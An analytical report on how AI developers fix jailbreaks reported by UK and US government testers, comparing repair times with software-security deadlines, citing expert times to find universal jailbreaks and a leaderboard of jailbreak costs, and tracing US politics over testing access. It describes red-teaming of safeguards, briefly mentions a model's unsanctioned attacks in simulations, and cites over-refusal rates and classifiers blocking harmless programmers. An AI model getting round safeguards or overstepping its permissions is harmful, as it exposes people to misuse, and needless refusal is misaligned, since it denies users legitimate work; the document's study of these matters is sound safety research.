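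A shallow repair can still be effective. A software patch can remove a flaw for good, while a retrained classifier will probably still miss some variants of an attack. Withdrawing access stops every attack, but only until access is restored. So a one-day repair is reassuring when the fault was in ordinary code. If a developer claimed to have fixed a universal jailbreak in a day, it would be reasonable to suspect that it had blocked little more than one version of the attack.

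Good responses often combine quick fixes with deeper ones. A company can switch off a feature today, block the known attack this week and retrain the model over the following months. A single figure for the time to fix could refer to any of these steps, and developers don't always say which one they mean.

### Deadlines in ordinary software security

Vendors of conventional software have faced public expectations about repair times for years. Google Project Zero (2019), a team that looks for flaws in Google's and other companies' products, gives a vendor 90 days to release a fix after the team reports a flaw. If the vendor meets the deadline, the team publishes the technical details 30 days after the fix. If not, it publishes them on day 90, although a vendor that is nearly ready can have another 14 days. When attackers are already using a flaw, the deadline is seven days.

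The team adopted deadlines after its researchers had spent more than a decade letting vendors decide when to fix flaws. Many fixes took over six months, and some never came. By July 2025, the team had applied its 90-day deadline to 2,131 flaws and had published only 95 of them without a fix. Of the flaws reported since the 14-day extension became available in 2015, vendors fixed 85% within 90 days and another 12% within the extension.

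Vendors tend to fix flaws close to the deadline they are given. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a preprint from NIST and two universities, sampled 1,417 advisories from the Zero Day Initiative, which buys reports of flaws and passes them to vendors with a 120-day deadline. The median time from report to fix was between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026. Google's Chrome browser was quicker, with a median for reports from outsiders of 50 days in 2020 to 2023 and 36 to 45 days in 2026. When a report credited an AI system with finding the flaw, Chrome's median was 16 to 26 days.

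The US government sets stricter deadlines for federal agencies to fix flaws in their own systems. The deadlines apply to flaws that attackers are known to have used, which the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) lists in a catalogue. When the rule began in 2021, agencies had two weeks to fix flaws given a public identification number that year and six months for those numbered earlier, according to ITPro's *CISA gives civilian agencies two weeks to patch recent security exploits* (2021).

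In June 2026, CISA (2026) issued a directive that requires agencies to fix high-risk flaws quickly and lets them put off the rest. FedRAMP (2026), the programme that approves cloud services for federal use, lists the directive's four criteria for ranking flaws: whether the system is exposed to the public, whether attackers have used the flaw, whether they can automate the attack, and how much damage the flaw allows. Agencies have three days to fix flaws that rank worst on all four criteria, according to *CISA Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Prioritize Vulnerability Patching by Risk* (Smith, 2026).

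One business day is very fast by comparison, and shorter even than the three-day federal deadline. That deadline probably wouldn't have applied, since no one has reported attackers using the flaws CAISI found. The 20 days for Fable 5 are well below Chrome's usual median. OpenAI must also have patched the seven biological jailbreaks in ChatGPT Agent in less than 80 days, because testing began in May and the patches were ready by 17 July. All of these fixes would have met Project Zero's deadline. There is no way to tell whether the fixes for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 or Anthropic's redesign would have met it.

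AI developers have no agreed deadlines of their own. The closest thing is a scale that Anthropic drafted after the Fable 5 dispute, which grades a jailbreak by how far it takes the attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works for, how much effort an attack still requires, and how easy the technique is to obtain. CISA uses broadly similar criteria but sets deadlines in days. Anthropic promised only to start on "preliminary mitigations" immediately for the most severe jailbreaks, such as one already doing devastating damage to power grids or banks, and it proposed no time limit for milder ones.

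### Where the comparison fails

A change to a model on the developer's servers can reach every user at once, but a company that sells ordinary software has to release a patch and then wait for customers to install it. Earlier research cited by Lbath and colleagues found that patches for desktop software in large organisations can take more than six months to reach 90% of machines. The federal deadlines exist because of this delay in installing patches, which hardly applies to a hosted model.

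Hosting makes the first stage easier too, because the developer doesn't have to check that a patch works on thousands of different computers. Other web services have the same advantage, so the best comparison for ChatGPT Agent would be with flaws in email services or online banking, where OpenAI's one-day fix would probably look much more ordinary. That fix is also a single case compared with the median of many. Private security firms reported that fixes for other flaws in OpenAI's agents took four days to two weeks, which may be more typical.

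Lbath and colleagues count a patch as correct if it removes the root cause of a flaw without breaking the software. In ordinary software, a programmer can usually find the cause, change it and rerun the old attack to see whether it still works. Even so, a study that Lbath and colleagues cite found that about 7% of 4,080 security fixes had not fully removed the flaw. Their definition fits jailbreaks less well, because jailbreaks have no single faulty line of code.

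Few jailbreak fixes would meet that definition, because the flaw lies in how a model or classifier responds to a huge range of possible inputs, and the developer can only make success less likely. Anthropic considered the Fable 5 bypass dealt with when its new classifier blocked the technique in over 99% of cases. No one would consider a login page fixed if it still accepted one wrong password in a hundred. The time to fix a jailbreak is therefore the time until the developer decides that the remaining risk is acceptable, and two careful companies could reach that decision weeks apart.

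A jailbreak fix can also make the product worse for legitimate users, which is easily overlooked. The Fable 5 classifier, for example, interrupted more programmers doing harmless work. A developer can nearly always block an attack quickly by blocking more requests of all kinds, so repair time means little without the change in false alarms.

Project Zero's practice of publishing unfixed flaws would also be hard to copy. The team argues that this rarely helps attackers, because its reports usually cover only one part of an attack, and building the rest takes skill and time. A universal jailbreak, however, may be usable as soon as someone reads it. If a developer had no fix after 90 days, publishing the prompt could do harm, so the threat to publish would be less believable.

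### Which repair times reach the public

Developers choose which repairs to write about, and they mostly write about finished ones. Two government findings are missing from the table because no repair is on record: the jailbreaks of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024 and the unsanctioned attacks by GPT-6 Astra in simulations in 2026. Government testers published detailed results for both. By contrast, OpenAI and Anthropic reported a fix for nearly every finding they described in September 2025.

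OpenAI has published some results that make it look bad. On the day it released GPT-5, it disclosed that one jailbreak still worked, and it also admitted that UK AISI had not verified the repair of GPT-5.5. Besides avoiding bad publicity, companies have a decent reason to keep quiet about an open weakness, because attackers read system cards too.

Still, a little selection can distort the picture a lot. OpenAI's September 2025 post covers two flaws found by CAISI and more than a dozen reports from UK AISI, and it gives a repair time only for CAISI's two. Suppose that repair times follow an exponential distribution, in which most are fairly short and a few are very long, and that their average is m. The expected time for the fastest of n independent repairs is then

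m/n

If repairs took two weeks on average, the fastest of 14 would take about one day. A developer with ordinary repair times could therefore truthfully publish a one-day fix. OpenAI may have had a more innocent reason for choosing this example, since repairing a software flaw has a clear end date, unlike months of work on a classifier. Either way, the one-day figure can't be used to estimate how long OpenAI usually takes.

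For conventional flaws, Project Zero publishes vendors' failures as well as their successes. It labels the public entry "Deadline-Exceeded" if a vendor misses the deadline. If a vendor refuses to fix the flaw, it publishes the entry as "WontFix" with its assessment of the vendor's reasons. Anyone can therefore check that vendors met the deadline 95.5% of the time. No public register does this for jailbreaks and other flaws reported to AI developers, so none lists the reports that a company declined or never acted on.

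Fix rates can be much lower in complete records than in success stories. Lbath and colleagues found that software owners fixed 58% to 94% of the flaws reported in small batches of carefully checked reports, but only 5% to 26% of those reported in bulk. One of the bulk senders was Anthropic, which uses its models to find flaws in other people's software. By November 2026, the recipients had fixed 165 of the 3,216 flaws Anthropic had reported to them directly. Nobody outside Anthropic can calculate the same fraction for the jailbreaks that people report to the company.

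Government testers' reports are among the most carefully checked, and the testers meet regularly with the developer's engineers. A high repair rate would therefore be unsurprising, and it would be a poor guide to how developers respond when a stranger reports a jailbreak.

### How AI companies handle reports from outsiders

Two independent studies give some idea of how people unknown to a developer fare when they report flaws, but both examine policies and reporting forms, so they can't show how long repairs take. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, collected the disclosure policies of 264 AI companies. They found that 36% had no public way to report a flaw and only 18% addressed AI-specific risks in their policies. Among the companies that provide models, only 8% had no reporting mechanism and about half addressed AI-specific risks.

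The policies accepted some kinds of flaw far more often than others. They accepted every kind of unauthorised access to data or accounts that they mentioned, and they accepted prompt injection in 10 of 14 mentions. Only three of the 11 policies that mentioned jailbreaks accepted them. Google said it excluded jailbreaks because they affect only the user's own session and a complete fix may not be feasible. OpenAI excluded some AI issues because they "cannot be fixed directly", and Meta excluded results that testers can't reproduce consistently.

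Companies therefore seem most willing to accept flaws they can fix quickly and permanently. If the government institutes had reported through the ordinary channels, almost any company would have accepted the flaws CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent, but many of UK AISI's jailbreaks might have been out of scope. The numbers are small, however, and a company that excludes a problem from its main programme doesn't necessarily ignore it. Google sends some of these reports to a separate channel, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have paid people specifically to find universal jailbreaks.

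About 65% of the policies that mentioned AI gave some timetable for responding to or resolving a report, compared with 31% of those that didn't. Piao and colleagues found that the commitments ranged from "within 90 days" to a promise to reply as soon as possible, which isn't much use for holding anyone to a deadline.

For *FLARE-AI* (2026), Longpre, Zhu and colleagues compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and consulted 49 experts, some of them from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Many researchers didn't know which reporting channels existed or which one applied to their finding. Recipients also don't pass reports on to other developers by default, even though one jailbreak may work on several companies' models. Whoever finds the jailbreak has to fill in a different form for each company, so developers hear about it on different days, and some never hear about it.

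The forms also leave out details needed to check a fix later. Most have a field for the model's name but no standard one for its version or for whether the person reached it through a website, another company's product or the API. A jailbreak might stop working in one of these but not in another. Longpre and colleagues have built a shared form that records these details and can send the same report to several developers and databases at once. This would give every developer the same starting date, but developers still wouldn't have to report when they had finished the fix.

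In March 2026 Lockheed Martin and the AI Policy Network asked NIST for an AI counterpart to CVE, the public catalogue that gives each known software flaw a number, according to the Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026). The entries could leave out technical detail, which would make a catalogue of working jailbreaks dangerous. Willis (2025) announced that Project Zero would start publishing the company, the product, the report date and the deadline within about a week of each report. An attacker would learn almost nothing from a similar entry for a jailbreak, since developers already admit that their models probably have some. If developers later had to add the date of the repair, or a note that they had declined to make one, the published repair times would no longer cover only the cases they chose to describe.

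## Whether safeguards have become harder to break

Fixing a jailbreak quickly does little good unless the next one takes more time, skill or money to find. UK AISI measures this difficulty mainly by how long one of its experts needs to find a universal jailbreak. By that measure, some companies' safeguards against biological misuse became much stronger between 2024 and 2025. Progress is less evident in cybersecurity, where OpenAI's safeguards were still broken within hours in 2026.

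### Ten minutes and seven hours

UK AISI's expert testers pose as attackers and try to get answers that the developer's policy forbids. They stop when they find a universal jailbreak that leaves the answers nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards. The result is the time they spent finding that jailbreak.

The main published figures are in the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025). It compares the safeguards of two leading systems, released six months apart, on requests about biological misuse. An expert broke the earlier system's safeguards in 10 minutes with an attack that was already public. Breaking the later system's took more than 7 hours and required a new attack. UK AISI put the difference at about 40-fold and expected that a novice would need far longer. The report doesn't name either system.

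UK AISI gives one time for each system, so luck could have made a difference. Suppose an attacker has the same chance of success in every minute of searching. If the two systems were equally strong, the chance that the second search would take at least r times as long as the first is

1/(1 + r)

For r = 40 this is about 2.4%, so the later system was probably stronger. But on the same assumption, a 95% confidence interval for the true ratio runs from about 1 to 1,560, so 40 is a very rough estimate. UK AISI studied more than 30 systems and may have chosen this pair for its contrast. The better evidence is that a public attack was enough to break one system, while the other required a new attack.

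The British government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, said "huge strides" were being made, but acknowledged that every system remained vulnerable and that protection varied between companies. The phrase seems fair for the best-defended systems, but UK AISI found that others could still be broken with basic, widely available jailbreaks.

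### The figures published since

UK AISI planned regular editions of the Trends Report, but by late November 2026 its blog listed no second edition. The table therefore combines the Trends Report with the times Xander Davies of UK AISI's red team gave in December 2025, the GPT-5.5 result covered by The Decoder, OpenAI's account of GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's account of Fable 5.

| System | Kind of misuse | Account published | Expert time to a universal jailbreak | Test conditions |
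|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unnamed, earlier of a pair | Biological | December 2025 | 10 minutes | A public attack was enough |
| Unnamed, released six months later | Biological | December 2025 | Over 7 hours | Required a new attack |
| Unnamed, possibly one of the pair | Biological | December 2025 | About 5 hours | Not disclosed |
| The same system as in the row above | Other kinds of harm | December 2025 | About 10 minutes | Not disclosed |
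| GPT-5.5 | Cyber | April 2026 | 6 hours | OpenAI supplied the malicious requests |
| Claude Fable 5 | Probably cyber | June 2026 | None found, but "progress towards" one | A brief initial test |
| GPT-5.6 | Cyber | July 2026 | Often within hours, in every round | Testers saw the monitor's reasoning, the exact policy and live classifier labels |

In December 2025 UK AISI said it had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested. It has since found them in GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, but no published result reports one in Fable 5. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a New York Times report published by The Indian Express in May 2026, said the institute had found major safety gaps in every leading model it had tested. That claim is less specific, since a major safety gap need not be a universal jailbreak.

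UK AISI has not published a time to jailbreak for GPT-6 Astra. The institute tested Astra and its successor in December without the usual safeguards, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test*, so the test measured only what the models could do.

OpenAI's own tests suggest that its cybersecurity safeguards have improved further. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also describes checks of whether Astra resists jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing. However, the refusal rate doesn't measure how long an expert would need to find a new attack.

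### Why cybersecurity is harder to protect

The published times don't show that biological safeguards took longer to break than cyber safeguards in 2026. No time is public for breaking the biological safeguards of any model released that year. The 2025 times for biological safeguards, about five hours and over seven hours, are also close to the six hours for GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards. In the only publicly described biological test of 2026, experts got an unnamed chatbot to explain how to make anthrax, but The Indian Express doesn't say how long they took.

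Comparisons within a single system are better evidence of a gap. Davies's team broke one system's safeguards against other kinds of harm far faster than its biological safeguards, though he did not say whether those other kinds included hacking. UK AISI reported that jailbreaks were often much easier to find outside biology. In OpenAI's tests, its monitoring of GPT-5.6 missed a larger share of dangerous cyber material than of dangerous biological material, although the two sets of examples may not have been equally difficult.

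The main reason is probably that so many cyber requests are legitimate. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex* system card, from February 2026, calls cyber capabilities "inherently dual-use". GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity capability. Logged-in users could use its riskier dual-use abilities by default, but OpenAI monitored that use and required only frequent users of those abilities to verify their identity. By July, OpenAI was blocking some of that work for ordinary users of GPT-5.6, but it still allowed debugging, security education and human-directed searches for vulnerabilities.

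The cost of strict blocking can be written as a ratio. Let f be the share of innocent requests that a safeguard blocks by mistake, r the share of harmful requests it catches, and N the number of innocent requests for each harmful one. The number of innocent requests blocked for each harmful request caught is then

fN/r

Suppose a safeguard blocks 1% of innocent requests and 90% of harmful ones. If there are 1,000 innocent requests for each harmful one, it blocks about 11 innocent requests for every harmful request it blocks. If there are 10,000, it blocks about 111. These numbers are invented, but the ratio of innocent to harmful requests is probably much higher for computer code than for work on dangerous viruses. The share of innocent requests blocked is probably higher too, because a defender and an attacker may ask for exactly the same thing. Blocking both would make the product much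 less useful to people who protect computer systems.

Biology has the same problem on a smaller scale. In OpenAI's tests of the models without their monitors, GPT-5.4 wrongly refused 30.4% of harmless requests about advanced biology, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 1.1%. Over the same period, the share of unsafe responses to the most severe biological requests rose from 3.9% to 5.7%. The drop in wrong refusals may justify that increase if the monitors catch most of the unsafe responses.

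The cyber safeguards were also newer. UK AISI had been attacking OpenAI's biological safeguards since May 2025, but OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity less than three months before it released GPT-5.5. So some of the gap may close as the cyber safeguards mature, although the number of legitimate requests will remain a problem.

### What the hours leave out

Testers are improving as well as safeguards, partly through automated techniques like the one UK AISI introduced in February 2026. If testers had better tools by April 2026, a safeguard that took six hours to break then could be stronger than one that took seven hours in 2025. UK AISI's published description also doesn't explain how it counts the time when the computer is working alone. An expert who sets up a search in twenty minutes and leaves it running overnight spends little time but may use a lot of computing.

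Testers with greater access also find a way past safeguards faster, but UK AISI did not say what the testers could see in the 10-minute and 7-hour tests. In some of its tests the safeguards differed from those on the public version, so the times could overstate or understate how hard the public version is to break. If later testers had more help, the safeguards may have improved even when the time to break them did not change.

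Even if a company's best-defended model takes a long time to jailbreak, its other products may still be easy to break, because a company may put its strongest safeguards on only some of them. OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra classifiers that the cheaper Luna lacked. Protection can also vary within a category of harmful requests. UK AISI found that some models answered certain requests without any jailbreak, although other requests in the same categories were well protected.

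The hours needed to find a jailbreak also don't directly measure how dangerous it is. UK AISI measures whether the model complies, and warns that compliance doesn't show whether the answer is correct or whether a novice could use it. A jailbreak that takes six hours to find and yields a working attack on a bank is worse than one that takes ten minutes and yields bad advice. The Frontier Model Forum has released a first common framework for rating the severity of cyber jailbreaks, according to Business Standard's *Explained*. The framework should make it easier to compare what jailbreaks allow, but there is still no agreed way to measure how long they take to find.

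There are too few times to establish a trend for the industry, and most are for unnamed systems or a single company. The evidence does support the narrower claim that some developers have made certain attacks take much more effort.

### Whether government testing caused the improvement

Government testing led to some fixes at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2025, and OpenAI said UK AISI considered its safeguards substantially stronger afterwards. "They actually strengthen their system with us," Davies told the New York Times. But even if a developer fixed every weakness the institutes reported, most of its progress could still have come from other work.

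UK AISI itself credits several changes at the companies. They trained models differently, as with OpenAI's deliberative alignment, which teaches a model to reason about safety rules before it answers. They also added monitoring, such as Anthropic's classifiers, and put more effort into finding and quickly fixing universal jailbreaks. Government testers contributed to the jailbreak work and helped improve the monitoring, but the companies had their own reasons to build it. OpenAI and Anthropic introduced their strict biological safeguards under their own risk policies. They also found jailbreaks without government help, through Anthropic's bug bounty and OpenAI's automated searches and private testers.

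Commercial pressure can lead companies to strengthen safeguards or to loosen them. A company can lose customers, or access to its own market, after a public failure, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. Customers also dislike refusals, and Anthropic loosened Fable 5's safeguards within months of restoring the model.

Improvements in model capability probably don't explain the progress. UK AISI used results from a public competition to compare models' scores on hard science questions with their resistance to attack. Differences in capability accounted for less than 10% of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). UK AISI concluded that a safeguard's strength depends mostly on how much effort the developer puts into it. Government testing could increase that effort, but so could any of the other causes.

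### Comparing developers

FAR.AI, the research organisation that had earlier tested OpenAI's biological safeguards, came closest to testing these explanations. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap in Frontier AI Model Safeguards* (2026) describes how it ran the same 1,500 attacks on models from four developers. The attacks combined publicly documented techniques and covered cybersecurity and weapons. FAR.AI counted an attack as universal if it worked on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in one domain.

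| Model | Universal jailbreaks found | Approximate cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | 448 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 249 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | More than $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | More than $14,200 |

Anthropic and OpenAI have the longest public records of repairing their safeguards with government testers. CAISI announced its agreements with Google DeepMind and xAI less than three months before these results. One would expect this pattern if government testing made safeguards stronger.

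Google's case complicates that explanation, because UK AISI had also tested Gemini and found major gaps, and it expanded its partnership with Google DeepMind in December 2025.

Gemini 3.1 Pro still had hundreds of universal jailbreaks, so testing alone is evidently not enough. The depth of the testing and the company's response to the results may matter more.

The two stronger companies also had an earlier chance to defend against FAR.AI's methods, because FAR.AI had attacked previous safeguards at both. FAR.AI deliberately kept the test fairly easy by leaving out more complex attacks, and it warned that a result with no failures did not certify a model as secure. UK AISI's experts, with much better access, had found universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 within hours.

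A broader survey doesn't separate the causes either, because its published totals don't distinguish models that governments had tested from those they hadn't. Tech Against Terrorism, a London organisation, put 627 requests to 134 models, and all but two models gave information useful for an attack, according to The National's *Test shows AI models likely to give advice for terrorist attacks* (2026). The test seems to have been strict, because users who said they were terrorists got a usable response in just under 2% of cases.

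UK AISI has seen less progress in protecting open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, but this is weak evidence that government testing strengthened the safeguards on other models. Developers can't patch copies of open-weight models that people already have, and users can also strip out the refusal training and switch off any monitors. All 13 models in the survey that had lost their safeguards this way failed. Open-weight models would therefore lag behind even if government testing had no effect on the others.

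Following developers as they enter government testing would be more informative. In May 2026, UK AISI announced a partnership with Microsoft that includes safeguard testing. An independent team could measure how long it takes to break Microsoft's safeguards early in the partnership and again a year later, and do the same for a developer without such a partnership. If the time rose sixfold at Microsoft and threefold at the other company, testing might account for the extra factor of two. The team would need the same skills, tools and access on both dates. It would also need several companies in each group, because one company may simply have decided to spend more on safeguards.

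A developer could run a cleaner experiment privately. It could keep two copies of its safeguards, one with only the repairs from its own work and one that also had the repairs prompted by government reports. Fresh teams could then attack both copies without knowing which was which. If they took about as long to break each one, the government reports had added little to that developer's own work.

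## What government testing depends on: access, money, independence and publication

Government testers could find the weaknesses in OpenAI's and Anthropic's models because the companies gave them access. The 2024 agreements with CAISI were not legally binding, as Jackson noted in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (2024), and UK AISI has no power to demand access to a model either. In 2026 the White House began to influence who saw new models before release and what CAISI could publish about them.

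### Who sees a new model first

Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos 5.1 from UK AISI before releasing it on 1 September 2026, the first time the company had left the institute out of its pre-release testing, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, told a parliamentary committee that no organisation outside the United States had access to the model, but this doesn't explain why Anthropic withheld it.

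On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until the US government had reviewed them, according to CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*. The request reportedly came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior official told Politico that the administration wanted to secure US systems before its partners received the models. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* quotes the official as saying this had been "our policy with every new frontier model".

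A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. OpenAI declined to comment. The British government played down the effect and said UK AISI was still working closely with the US government and both companies. The date of the request is not public, so the request may or may not explain why Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1.

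UK AISI had tested both Claude Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra before their releases. The official's remark about a standing policy can still be accurate if US agencies had been testing models first. That order would be sensible because an agency that learns what a new model can break into has time to repair its own systems.

But testing in sequence uses up time. Suppose a developer has a model ready 42 days before launch. The June executive order asks developers to give the government certain models for up to 30 days, and if US agencies used all 30, UK AISI would have 12. That is plenty of time to find a jailbreak, since UK AISI needed only six hours for GPT-5.5. It is probably too little for several rounds of repair and retesting, since rounds on OpenAI's biological safeguards in 2025 averaged up to about three weeks each. The two governments could avoid most of this problem by testing in parallel,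 as they did in 2024.

The administration soon changed its mind. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that American developers could again share models with UK AISI before release, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The next day Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, confirmed that the institute would keep its access. The Telegraph attributed the reversal to his lobbying. Narayan credited a summit with King Charles III for bringing ministers and technology executives together. When Bloomberg asked how long the arrangement would last, he said that a country that relied on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*.

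UK AISI seems to have regained access. Its October study of Mythos 5 included results for Mythos 5.1, and in December it published results for GPT-6.2 Astra. Neither set of results proves that AISI had the model before release. The White House made the request privately and dropped it within weeks of the first report, so it could presumably make a similar request again.

### Money and staff

CAISI received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* puts CAISI's money at about one-eighth of UK AISI's annual budget, which would make the British budget about $80 million. Transformer puts CAISI's funding for the year at about $15 million, because it includes half of a $10 million government loan spread over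 two years, and UK AISI's at almost six times that, or a little under $90 million. The two accounts roughly agree about the British budget and differ mainly in how they count the American one.

UK AISI also has more than three times as many staff as CAISI, according to Transformer. Its funding is almost six times as large, so it has nearly twice as much per employee, which helps with salaries and computing. Michael Kratsios, the president's top science official, told a House hearing in July that government struggles to recruit expert testers because they can easily earn more at private companies. He agreed that CAISI needed more resources.

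Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman, has sponsored a bill that would write CAISI into law and give it $20 million a year. He thinks CAISI will eventually need closer to $100 million, but House rules prevented the committee from exceeding the appropriators' ceiling. At $20 million, CAISI would have only about a quarter of UK AISI's budget.

A small team can still make an important discovery. CAISI found the flaws in ChatGPT Agent in a year when it received $10 million. Money probably matters more for the work that follows. UK AISI spent months on OpenAI's safeguards in 2025, but a team that has to move on to the next model can't do that, and it might easily drop the retesting of old repairs.

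### CAISI's directors and reporting lines

Collin Burns became director of CAISI in April 2026, and the White House removed him after four days. Officials had realised that he used to work for Anthropic, according to a Washington Post report cited in MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*. A past job with a developer evidently did not rule out everyone, since Paul Christiano, the centre's head of AI safety, used to work at OpenAI, though it is reasonable to worry about a developer's former employee overseeing tests of that company and its rivals. Some officials thought the removal stemmed from the administration's feud with Anthropic, according to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal report in Hindustan Times.

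Chris Fall, a former Energy Department official, took over about a week later and resigned in July. A Commerce Department official said his appointment had been interim from the start (Bennet, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, 2026). Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, became acting head in addition to his main job. In November CAISI still had no permanent leader, which left it in a weak position to persuade developers to share their secrets and other officials to take its findings seriously.

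The centre's new name, CAISSI, adopted in the autumn, is probably the least important of the changes. President Trump's September order for now defines "Super Intelligence" as covering the same technologies as "AI", as TechRadar explained, so the name alone doesn't change what the centre may test.

The move towards the White House could matter much more. On 12 October The Information reported that three senior officials from the centre would move there and report to Kratsios and to Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Six months earlier, according to CNA, Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, had invited both men to help manage the centre. In November two former officials told AP that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, which may be the same arrangement or a looser one. The centre remains part of the Commerce Department.

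Supporters of the move told AP it could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. A White House official told The Information that coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown that the centre's leaders needed to be closer to where AI decisions were made. The Fable 5 episode supports this argument, since CAISI had little influence on the decision to take the model off the market. The White House also left CAISI out of Gold Eagle, a programme it launched in July to coordinate reports of software vulnerabilities, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months*.

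Critics fear that political appointees will alter or mute the centre's findings to please the technology industry. Amos Toh, a lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice, also told AP that the administration was treating model safety as a national security matter that calls for secrecy, at the expense of consumer protection, privacy and civil rights.

Cairncross's role makes these fears somewhat more plausible. His office reportedly asked the developers to withhold new models from UK AISI, and he was one of the officials who told CAISI in June to stop publishing its assessments. Some of the centre's senior staff would now report to him. Protecting US systems is a legitimate aim, and neither earlier decision shows that he would change a test result, but outsiders would find it hard to tell if he did.

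Testers can be close to political leaders and still publish their findings. Jade Leung, UK AISI's chief technology officer, is also the British prime minister's AI adviser, and the institute has kept publishing findings that embarrass developers. The American move would be easier to defend if CAISI also had a guaranteed right to publish.

### What CAISI can still publish

CAISI's May 2026 agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI were a sharp change for an administration that had put speed first, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The announcement then disappeared from the Commerce Department's website, and The Wall Street Journal reported that White House officials had told CAISI to remove it. Its removal doesn't mean the agreements ended, and in July Transformer's sources said CAISI was still testing frontier models.

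In June, about a week after the president signed his executive order, Cairncross and other officials told CAISI to stop releasing model assessments while the government put the order into effect, according to the Journal's sources. Some officials took the halt as a sign that Cairncross and his allies wanted more control over testing. In August the White House also kept the details of its new testing framework private, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (2026).

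CAISI still published some assessments after June. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), a 21-page public report completed on 8 July, calls the Chinese open-weight model's performance on safeguards and security "mixed". Two weeks later, CAISI and UK AISI published a joint assessment of another Chinese model, Kimi K3. Kimi K3 scored 32.2% on a test of writing exploits for known software flaws, while leading American models averaged 76.2%.

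The joint assessment does not name those American models, as Shen pointed out in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. The testers had also switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their maximum capability, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, so the results don't show how well those safeguards work. UK AISI's own comparison of open and closed models, published the same month, named GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 as the two best performers in a simulated network attack, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*.

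The June instruction therefore seems to have applied mainly to American models, at least at first. The public can read the US government's opinion of a Chinese model's safeguards, but not of the safeguards on the products most Americans use. One reason to keep some of these results secret is that a detailed account of an American model's hacking skills or weak safeguards could help an adversary. But UK AISI has published similar results on the same companies' models without describing its attacks.

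AP says Congress asked about the missing reports in August, although Senator Ted Budd had already raised the matter in his June letter. Five Democratic senators wrote to the administration on 3 August, but they asked how it was deciding to limit access to advanced models, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*. They requested an unclassified answer within 30 days. In November the White House did not respond to AP's specific questions about the centre.

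Congress may soon press harder. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both chambers in November and that incoming committee chairs have promised investigations that would include AI companies. The chairs will be able to issue subpoenas from January, but it isn't clear whether CAISI's reports are a priority for them.

The halt removes the best available source for checking claimed repairs. A developer can quote a good verdict from CAISI, as Anthropic did over Fable 5, and leave out a bad one.

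A useful public note on a retest could be very short, giving only the model version, the date, whether the testers reran the old attack or looked for new ones, and whether they succeeded. None of this would help an attacker much. UK AISI published something close to this when it reported that it had been unable to verify the final safeguards on GPT-5.5.

### Why recent system cards credit UK AISI

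Transformer observed in July that OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 both list several vulnerabilities found by UK AISI and none found by CAISI. It took this as a sign that UK AISI had been better at the work. GPT-5.6 fits that description well, since UK AISI found universal jailbreaks in every round. Fable 5 is a weaker example, since Anthropic says UK AISI had only made progress towards a universal jailbreak.

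Secrecy could account for some of the gap. Under the June order, security agencies measure models' cyber capabilities in a classified process, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026). If CAISI contributed to classified tests of GPT-5.6, OpenAI might not be free to describe the findings. Secrecy is a weaker explanation for Fable 5, which Anthropic released only a week after the president signed the order. CAISI's 2025 remit also includes leading "unclassified evaluations", although it may work with the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept. Ditches ‘Safety’ in AISI Rebrand*.

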